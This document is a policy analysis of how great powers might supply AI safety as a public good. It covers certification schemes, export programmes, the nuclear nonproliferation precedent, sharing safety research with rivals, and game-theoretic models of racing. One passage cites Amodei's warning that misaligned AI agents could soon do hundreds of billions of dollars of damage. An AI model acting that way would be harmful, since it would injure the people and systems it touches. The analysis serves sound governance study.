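Aviation is an easier case than AI because an aircraft has to land, and American officials can refuse to let it into the country. Its passengers also include Americans, whose safety gives the government a reason to pay for the inspections. An AI model, by contrast, can reach American users through a download, and an accident abroad can harm Americans who never use the model.

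### A certificate for AI regulators

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI, meaning all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them.

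The standards could require licences for AI companies, for large data centres and for models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so a country wouldn't have to show its most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors. Small countries that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies.

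Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries. The strongest version would require every member to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Normally, each state would like others to bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this version, a state that failed to restrict trade would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would go ahead unless members acted together to avoid it.

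If losing trade with certified countries would cost the fifth jurisdiction $3 billion a year, it would adopt the safety method and end up about $1 billion worse off than before the scheme existed. Japan was in a similar position under one reading of the Basel accord.

The import ban passes the test, since any certified country could sell its AI products to the others, but the export controls might not. Trager and colleagues write in a footnote that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying AI chips, because existing restrictions also depend on other factors. China could therefore meet every safety standard and still be refused the chips, so its officials would have to decide whether access to foreign markets alone made certification worthwhile.

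Working out which goods to ban would also be hard. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues point to systems that certify timber by tracking it through every owner from the forest to the shop, and to digital methods of recording where a file came from. They accept that controls on software would need further development. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer and leaves no record would be especially hard to catch.

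The system could also unravel if one or two of the largest markets left, because the trade restrictions would then cost outsiders less and members more, and other countries might follow. This gives the great powers influence over the rules, since the system could hardly survive without them. But it doesn't have to begin with all of them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start it and add members later, and that a state could run its own ratings alongside the international ones, as the US does through the FAA.

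### Offers of technology

A great power can also reward others for following its standard, perhaps with access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that sharing frontier AI and its benefits could encourage states to join a system of safety rules, though they offer this more speculatively than their other proposals. But a model useful for medicine may also be useful for making weapons, which limits what a careful provider can share.

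The United States already has a programme for promoting its AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Groups the Commerce Department selects can receive help from American diplomats, faster consideration of their export licences and referrals for government financing, though the department guarantees none of these. The department had received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

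Under the programme, at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. The company that owns the model must be at least 51% American-owned, unless the model's weights are open and an American-controlled company deploys and supports it. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. The department may let a foreign company supply the hardware or the model for its own country, but only in exceptional cases that serve the American national interest.

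The criteria for choosing packages include cybersecurity, and the department favours those that meet American or comparable standards, which could make some buyers safer. Foreign hospitals and ministries would also get whatever safeguards American developers had built into their models, even if their governments had never passed an AI law. An American standard might spread quite widely this way.

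But the programme fails the test. None of the criteria concern how the buyer's government regulates AI, so a country doesn't improve its chance of getting a package by requiring incident reports or testing models before release. The call says that proposals are generally stronger where American support could influence a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government considering Chinese suppliers may therefore attract a better American offer than one with strict safety rules and no interest in buying from China.

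In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt linked America's leadership in AI to its ability to export AI to allies, and said the programme should help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". If those standards included a serious safety requirement, the government could make financing depend on meeting it, but at present the government uses the offer to win customers.

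In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Soon after the exports began, the two superpowers added safeguards, working together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, describes this sequence.

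### The nuclear precedent

The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for great powers enforcing a safety standard that favours them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 protected the lead of the five states that already had nuclear weapons by letting them keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the other members could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards, and the five promised to pursue disarmament.

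Some scholars see the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everybody else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that it needed elements of both. Most states complied voluntarily because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, but a few wanted the bomb regardless and the superpowers had to coerce them. Coercion would have been impractical if most states had resisted, but without it the few might have undermined the treaty for everyone.

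The two superpowers also had to "collude". According to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, this let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were willing to collude because each had had trouble with a newly nuclear ally, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They also concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

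The example of two hostile neighbours helps explain why so many states complied willingly. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier treats the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of many local prisoner's dilemmas between such neighbours. The table shows invented payoffs for one neighbour, and the other's are the same.

| | Neighbour has no bomb | Neighbour builds one |
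|---|---|---|
| **Build a bomb** | 3 | −2 |
| **Don't build one** | 0 | −5 |

Each state does better by building a bomb, whatever the other does, so both build one and end up with −2. Now suppose the superpowers threaten a penalty of 4 against any state that builds a bomb. Building one now brings −1 if the other state doesn't build and −6 if it does, so each state does better without a bomb. Both end up with 0, and the superpowers never have to impose the penalty. The threat makes both states safer than if nobody had interfered.

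A state that gave up the bomb could expect the superpowers to stop its neighbours from building one, which is the best reply to the charge that the treaty served only the great powers. The superpowers' motives were still selfish. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work the forum also reviews, argues that the United States wasn't trying to provide public goods when it restrained other countries' nuclear programmes, though such goods could be "welcome by-products". In the joint-products model, other countries' security was the public product, and the superpowers' military advantage was the private one.

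Historians disagree about how much of this the superpowers planned. Leopoldo Nuti, another contributor to the forum, doubts that French and Chinese behaviour caused the change in policy. He thinks the Soviet Union was more worried about West Germany, and the United States became more cautious once Soviet missiles could reach it. If he is right, the superpowers cooperated more because each had become vulnerable to the other than because they wanted to control their allies.

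On paper, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties access to compliance, since a state that accepts safeguards can receive civilian nuclear technology. In practice, alignment with the United States often mattered too. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary under President Carter, said of the objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States kept pressing Pakistan, Israel and South Africa not to test or display their weapons, but it was gentler with useful partners than it might have been with others. In 2008 it also opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty. These exceptions weakened the link between compliance and access but did not destroy it, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

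The precedent is less encouraging for AI. The NPT prevented many new dangers even though it let the superpowers keep their weapons, but an AI standard that exempted the two great powers would miss most of the risk. In the earlier example where the leader and its rival account for most of the danger, removing the risk in all three smaller jurisdictions would lower the combined chance of a major accident only from 9.6% to 8.8%. Small states would also have good reason to object to inspections that the leading developers escaped.

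Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers also clearly shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb, while their interests in AI regulation diverge. They do see some overlap, since no great power wants a global catastrophe, or wants small groups to be able to threaten it with openly available models. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that could help a terrorist build a biological weapon would come closest to the nuclear case. But even this rule would hurt China's companies more than America's, because they depend more on open weights.

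Non-proliferation is becoming harder to enforce. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that cooperation between the superpowers held the system together and that their growing rivalry is eroding it. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect declining American influence to make agreements harder to reach and maintain, and think the United States will have to "pay more" for those it gets. The same could happen with AI, because a country that can buy a good Chinese system without safety conditions will want more from Washington in return for accepting them.

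## Sharing safety while keeping a technological lead

A state can attach safety conditions to its AI only as long as other countries prefer its systems to its rival's. It therefore has reason to worry that its safety work will help the rival catch up. The fifth premise of the argument is that a great power can supply safety to the world without losing its technological lead. It could lose the lead by giving away knowledge that makes the rival's systems more capable, or by slowing its own companies.

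### Safety-capability entanglement

Blomquist and colleagues use the term safety-capability entanglement for the ties between safety work and more capable AI. They think a state can separate some safety work from capability fairly cleanly: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, tools for auditing a system's behaviour, and basic features such as shutdown mechanisms. The work they list as entangled includes alignment research, evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, improvements in reliability, and scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors.

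A content filter is an example of separable work. A small model reads each request to a chatbot, estimates how likely it is that the user wants help with something dangerous, and blocks the request if that likelihood is too high. The chatbot doesn't change, so a Chinese company that copied an American filter would make its product safer without making it more intelligent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of entangled work. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model rates highly. People may prefer a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb, but they also prefer one that follows instructions and gets its facts right, so the same training can improve both safety and performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical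 Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses it as an example of safety research that also improves performance. The paper adds that safety work can make a system more suitable for use even if the system learns nothing new. For example, an army might buy a model once it is reliable enough to trust.

The categories are too broad for a government to use in deciding what to share, so it would have to judge each method separately. Blomquist and colleagues put evaluation on both lists, depending on how much AI reasoning it needs. They also say in one place that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, leads to riskier applications, and in another that it can be separated from capability. Both descriptions could be right, because one interpretability tool might only detect deception while another helps engineers make the model faster.

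### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capability score.

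Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

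| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round safeguards | −31.4% |
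| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a better score and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

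These correlations don't show how much capability a rival would gain from a particular safety method. More capable models do better on ETHICS, but a method that raises a model's ETHICS score might not improve its mathematics. To measure that gain, researchers would have to test a model's other abilities before and after applying the method.

The results are more useful for predicting which safety problems a rival will solve without help. If Chinese models become more truthful as they become more capable, the United States gains little by helping with truthfulness. But more capable models did not resist jailbreaks better, and they had more knowledge useful for weapons, so American help with these problems would make more difference.

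The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because models of the time got them wrong, may once have measured something distinct from general ability. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change, so a government shouldn't treat their figures as a permanent guide to what is safe to share.

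### When a leader gains by sharing

A leading state gains from sharing a safety method if the rival's systems become safer, and loses if the rival becomes more capable. A self-interested leader will share the method if

a × Δp × L > C

Here a is the chance that the rival uses the method, Δp is the resulting fall in the yearly chance of a major accident, and L is the leader's loss from such an accident. C is the leader's yearly loss from whatever else the rival learns.

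In the earlier example of concentrated development, the leader had a 6% chance of causing a major accident and its rival had a 3% chance. A method that halved the rival's risk would lower the combined chance by about 1.4 percentage points. If the leader would bear a quarter of a $2 trillion loss, that reduction would be worth $7 billion a year to it, provided the rival uses the method. The table compares two methods that would work equally well, with invented figures for adoption and leakage.

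| | Content filter | Training method that also improves performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival uses it | 40% | 95% |
| Leader's gain in safety | $2.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Leader's loss from the leak | $0.2 billion | $9 billion |
| Whole world's gain in safety | $11.2 billion | $26.6 billion |

The leader shares the filter and withholds the training method. But the rival is much more likely to use the training method than the filter, because the method would make its product better as well as safer. Entanglement between safety and capability makes rivals more likely to adopt a published safety method, but it also gives the leader a reason to withhold such methods.

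Withholding the training method saves the leader about $2.3 billion and costs the world, including the leader, $26.6 billion worth of safety. Other countries could in principle pay the leader to publish. But the table probably overstates what they would gain, because a more capable rival may build more dangerous models. If the leak increased the chance of an accident by more than the method reduced it, publishing would leave everyone less safe.

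A leader can also share part of a method. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing general principles but not sensitive details. The next table applies the sharing condition to six kinds of safety work.

| Safety work | What a rival could learn | What a self-interested leader would do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions, response plans and shutdown procedures | Very little | Publish |
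| Software for running tests | Little, if it contains no sensitive questions | Publish |
| Standards for protecting model weights | Weaknesses in the leader's own security | Publish the standard but keep its own arrangements secret |
| Tests for help with weapons | Knowledge of weapons and a target to aim for | Share results or run tests through an intermediary |
| Ways of drawing out a model's full abilities | How to improve its own models | Withhold |
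| Training methods that improve performance | How to improve its own models | Withhold until the rival has something similar |

Methods for drawing out a model's abilities are particularly awkward to share with a rival because they can also improve the rival's models. Evaluators need these methods because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model performs below its best. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Some developers later built the same instruction into their products.

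For weapons tests, a laboratory in a third country could hold the questions, test a Chinese model and tell the developer only whether it passed. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest that evaluators can keep test data private in this way. The Chinese developer would also need to trust the laboratory with its model, so both sides would have to accept the same intermediary.

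Secrecy becomes less useful as the rival catches up. If Chinese researchers independently discover the training method, the leader loses nothing by publishing it, and can still gain if other developers haven't found it. A government that reviewed its secrets every few months could eventually release many of them. But the delay could leave the world without the method when it is most useful, just after companies have developed a new kind of model.

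Governments don't make most decisions about sharing safety research. Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety, although most of that research has no foreign co-authors. A state that wanted to withhold an alignment method might first have to stop its own scientists from publishing it.

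### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of safety research by the risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets unrelated to AI, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

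Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an incident. They mostly put into words what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Verification means checking a claim about a system, for example that a company used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. The inspector doesn't need to learn how the model works to confirm the claim. But a visit to a data centre could reveal its security arrangements, and a rival that helped design the checking equipment might hide a flaw in it that allowed cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

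Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train more capable models. The risks of joint evaluation depend on what is being tested. Two rivals can study whether models produce biased answers without revealing much, but a joint test of cyberattacks on power grids might require each to explain how its own grid works.

These conclusions broadly match what a self-interested leader would share. But Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits, so an area can pass their test because nobody has much to lose from it, even if it offers little benefit. Protocols could have this problem, since they contain little new knowledge. They are still worth having if, as the Singapore research priorities reported, many developers don't yet follow good practice.

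The Singapore group was more optimistic about sharing. It held that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what the research finds often helps every party and does little or no competitive harm, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Agreement on a list of problems is a good sign, but rivals can still keep the solutions secret. The group's priorities included aligning and supervising very capable systems, where a solution could be commercially valuable. The claim that sharing does little or no competitive harm is more convincing for the group's proposals on reporting serious incidents and tracing the actions of AI agents.

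### American help with nuclear safety

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such transfers of safety technology between rivals in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

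The case fits the sharing condition well. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so L was very large, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their weapons. A basic lock did not make a warhead more powerful, so C was small. C would have been larger if the lock had been built so deeply into the warhead that explaining the lock meant describing the warhead.

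American help to China was more extensive but concerned civil nuclear technology. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as the leader in every area they worked on. According to the American Foreign Service Association's history of the relationship (AFSA), the Department of Energy began helping China with nuclear security and safeguards in 1984. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or even years at American laboratories and the US nuclear regulator. They later took senior posts at home and introduced American practices there.

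The United States benefited from both safer Chinese facilities and changes in China's nuclear policy. With American help and encouragement, China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stopped exporting nuclear technology without safeguards and joined international groups that control sensitive exports. It is hard to say how much the technical help contributed to these changes, because American officials also offered other inducements. But the specialists who brought American practices home made it easier for China to adopt them, and a published manual might not have done the same.

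The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI helped organise a meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026 to keep discussion going.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the Soviet case to AI. It argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns against advancing China's capabilities, and suggests discussing risk management and incident reporting rather than technical matters. The nuclear precedent therefore supports sharing something like the content filter. It is less useful for the training method, because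 alignment training can change the whole model, whereas a lock can be separate from what makes a weapon powerful.

### The claim that a lead pays for caution

A technological lead might also help a country supply safety. If its companies are a year ahead, they could spend several months on testing and still be in front. Anthropic's Dario Amodei relies on this idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His argument has four premises.

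1. AI is advancing faster than developers can make it safe. Amodei points to AI systems that help build their successors and to the breach at Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

2. More time would make AI safer. An "extra year or two", if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

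3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous. The United States and other democracies can therefore slow down only as far as their lead allows.

4. Democracies can protect the lead while they slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

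Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an attempt at global coordination. The proposal would let a great power supply some safety before it reached an agreement with its rival. It would also benefit Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. For instance, protecting American models from distillation protects the company's revenue as well as America's lead. In the joint-products model, this private benefit makes the company more likely to act, but it also gives outsiders a reason to check which parts of the proposal improve safety.

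The second premise is plausible, but extra months would help more if companies spent them on testing than on preparing a larger model. The third premise is more contentious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead refers to, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it is unclear why the United States could still control it.

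### How much time the lead can buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. If Chinese companies kept progressing at the same rate regardless of what American companies did, a one-year American delay would put China about half a year ahead. The American lead would then be too short to cover even the lower end of Amodei's "year or two".

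But Chinese companies partly depend on American progress. They can distil American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid paying for failed experiments. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

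If f is the share of an American delay that also delays China, the remaining lead is

current lead − delay × (1 − f)

The table starts from a lead of 6.5 months. Negative numbers mean that China has moved ahead. The values of f are invented.

| American delay | China isn't delayed (f = 0) | Half is passed on (f = 0.5) | Four-fifths is passed on (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months | 5.3 months |
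| 12 months | −5.5 months | 0.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 24 months | −17.5 months | −5.5 months | 1.7 months |

To keep any lead after a one-year delay, the United States would need to pass on at least 46% of the delay to China, and after a two-year delay at least 73%. Nobody has measured this share, f, and it would probably fall during a long delay. Once Chinese models were as good as American ones, Chinese companies would have little left to copy and could take the lead without copying.

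The value of f also depends on how American companies slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated AI research to shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. If companies instead kept developing at full speed but released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also get access to those models about six months later, and the gap might stay the same or even grow.

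Delayed release therefore gives up less of the lead, but it also provides less protection. It allows more time for testing before the public can misuse a model, while the company continues to build and use more capable models internally. Delayed release would not have stopped the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches, for example. Preventing such accidents might require a slowdown that would give up more of the lead.

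Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the important American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems take over more research, a country with more computing power can run more of them and try more experiments at once. On this view, the United States could slow down now and speed up later if it had to.

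The advantage could be smaller. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units to China's one. The advantage also depends on export controls, which a later president could relax and smugglers already evade.

### What leaders do with a lead

A government that has time to be careful may not use it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow development because the United States had to stay ahead, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this would value an extra month of lead because it brings victory closer, and would consider it a waste to spend that month on tests unless they also helped to win.

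Competition at home adds to the problem. An American company may be six months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of another American company, so it can't use the national lead for testing unless its American competitors slow down too. If it pauses for three months to test a model, its customers may go to one of them. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He accepts that some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles and need the government's support.

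So far there is more evidence that companies are willing to be careful than that states are. Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Admitting evaluators could require the companies to give up some secrecy, but it doesn't oblige them to delay anything. The commitments are also voluntary, and each company knows that the other has made a similar one, so they don't show that either would accept a serious disadvantage alone. They are even weaker evidence of what a government would do if its rival refused to follow. A later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation and notes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

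Protecting the lead can also make the rival less careful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An editorial doesn't prove what Chinese leaders believe, and they might object to chip controls even if nobody linked them to safety. But Bauschard's question about how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage still needs an answer. If Chinese officials expected the United States to use a year of careful development to make its lead permanent, they would have a reason to spend that year catching up as fast as they could, with less time for testing.

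## Whether two rival great powers can supply safety

If American companies became more careful and Chinese companies hurried to overtake them, the world might end up no safer. In the earlier example, the leader has a 6% yearly chance of causing a major accident and its rival has 3%. If the leader halved its risk and the rival doubled its own, they would swap risk levels, and everyone else would face the same danger as before. The sixth premise of the argument is that the rival's response will not cancel the gain.

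If both powers removed their risk, the combined chance of an accident would fall to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% if only the leader did. The United States and China therefore have a lot to gain from supplying safety together, if they can do it while competing.

### Whether a public good needs one leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer hold the world economy together and the United States was not yet willing to. He treated economic stability as a public good in Olson's sense, and concluded that the world economy needed a single leader, or "one stabilizer".

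Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation works best under one dominant state, or hegemon. Their main evidence was that trade and currency exchange were unusually open under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and American dominance in the mid-twentieth. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) report in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that later tests on trade gave mixed results, and they regard the theory as largely discredited. If the theory held for AI, American dominance would be better for safety than a contest between near-equals.

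Snidal (1985) argued in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory combined two ideas. A benevolent hegemon pays for a public good and lets smaller states free-ride. A coercive hegemon makes the others contribute, much as a government collects taxes, and may keep most of the gains. An American government that paid for alignment research and published it would be benevolent, and one that closed its market to countries without an AI safety law would be coercive. Other countries could be better or worse off under a coercive hegemon than with no hegemon.

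Both versions assume that states can't act collectively, which Snidal thought was often wrong. He used the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a k-group, the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying a public good together even if all the others free-ride. Olson's privileged group is the case in which one state is enough. When a hegemon declines, it may no longer be willing to supply the good alone, but the states that have grown now have a larger stake in it. Snidal showed that the result can be better for the group and more fairly shared.

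In the earlier example, neither state would buy the second testing programme alone, but both would gain by splitting the cost, so they form a k-group. Two states that bargain successfully can therefore supply more safety than one hegemon that decides for itself.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought the critics had overstated their case. Even in a small group, each state's best choice depends on what the others do, and each knows things about itself that the others don't. Small numbers make bargaining possible but don't guarantee that it succeeds. Her own criticism was that the theory neglected politics. Trading partners may also have to fight each other, so a government cares about its partner's gains as well as its own.

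Gowa adds in a footnote that two states could in theory reach a deal that benefited both and left the balance of power unchanged. But each would need to know how much the other valued every outcome, and they would have to agree on a common scale for comparing their gains. She thinks this is unlikely in practice. For AI, American and Chinese officials would have to agree on how much a three-month testing period would hurt OpenAI compared with DeepSeek, when each company has an incentive to exaggerate the harm.

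### When two states pay and when each waits

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to spend $5 billion a year on safety. Precautions that a state takes with its own models are worth $3 billion to itself and $3 billion to the other. Research that both can use is worth $6 billion to each, whether one state or both fund it. The table shows each state's gain in billions of dollars, with A's first.

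| | Precautions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A pays | −2, 3 | 1, 6 |
| Neither pays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither state will take the precautions alone, because it would lose $2 billion. Together they form a k-group, since each gains $1 billion if both pay. But each would rather leave the precautions to the other and gain $3 billion, so they need a way to make each state's effort depend on the other's.

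Either state would fund the research even if the other did not, so both meet the provider's condition. But each gains far more if the other pays, so both may wait. Each government benefits from seeming unworried, because its rival is then more likely to pay. Its public scepticism about AI risk may therefore be partly a bargaining position, though it may also be sincere.

Repetition can solve the problem with precautions. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each stops paying for good once it finds that the other has stopped. A state that keeps paying gains $1 billion every year, while one that stops gains $3 billion this year and nothing afterwards. Each state does better to keep paying as long as it values a dollar of next year's gain at 67 cents or more today, and most governments value the near future more highly than that.

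But the race may end with one state winning a lasting advantage and no longer needing the other's cooperation. If the chance of that is 40% each year, a dollar of next year's gain from cooperation is worth about 57 cents today, even if the treasury discounts it by only 5%. Both states would then stop paying for safety. States that believe AI will soon settle the contest for good may therefore stop cooperating even if they are wrong.

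### How the distribution of power changes cooperation

Stone and colleagues built a more general model of repeated cooperation. It contains one leading state and any number of smaller ones. In each period the leading state chooses which states to ask for contributions and how much effort to demand, and the others decide how much to contribute. The amount of the good that state i produces is

qᵢ = wᵢ × aᵢ^β

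where wᵢ is the state's size, aᵢ is its effort and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a state has to quadruple its effort to double its output. At some point it becomes more efficient to bring in another state than to demand more of those already contributing. But a demanding standard drives away states that care less about the good, so the leader has to choose between a few states that do a lot and many that do a little.

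The kind of coalition a leading state forms depends on how dominant it is. A very large leading state builds institutions and forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition with shallower commitments and is more inclined to treat all states alike. Participation generally rises as the leader's strength declines, which supports Snidal against Kindleberger on how many states contribute, but not on how much each contributes.

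In the model, institutions help by letting states notice cheating and respond to it sooner. In the example of precautions, suppose an inspectorate let each state discover cheating after six months instead of a year. The value of a dollar of future gain would fall only to about 75 cents over those six months, and cooperation would again be in each state's interest despite the 40% yearly chance that the race ends.

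If the model holds for AI, then as China catches up, the United States should find it easier to get many countries to agree on modest rules than a few to agree on strict ones. But in the model, rivalry only limits who can join. Stone and colleagues give the example of economic sanctions, to which the target's allies won't contribute. Leaving China out of an AI safety coalition would be more serious, because the danger from Chinese models would remain and Chinese companies might work even harder to get ahead.

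### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

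A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning like this is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower lets the leader win as long as

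s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table shows the resulting chance that the race ends without a disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity of 0.2 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
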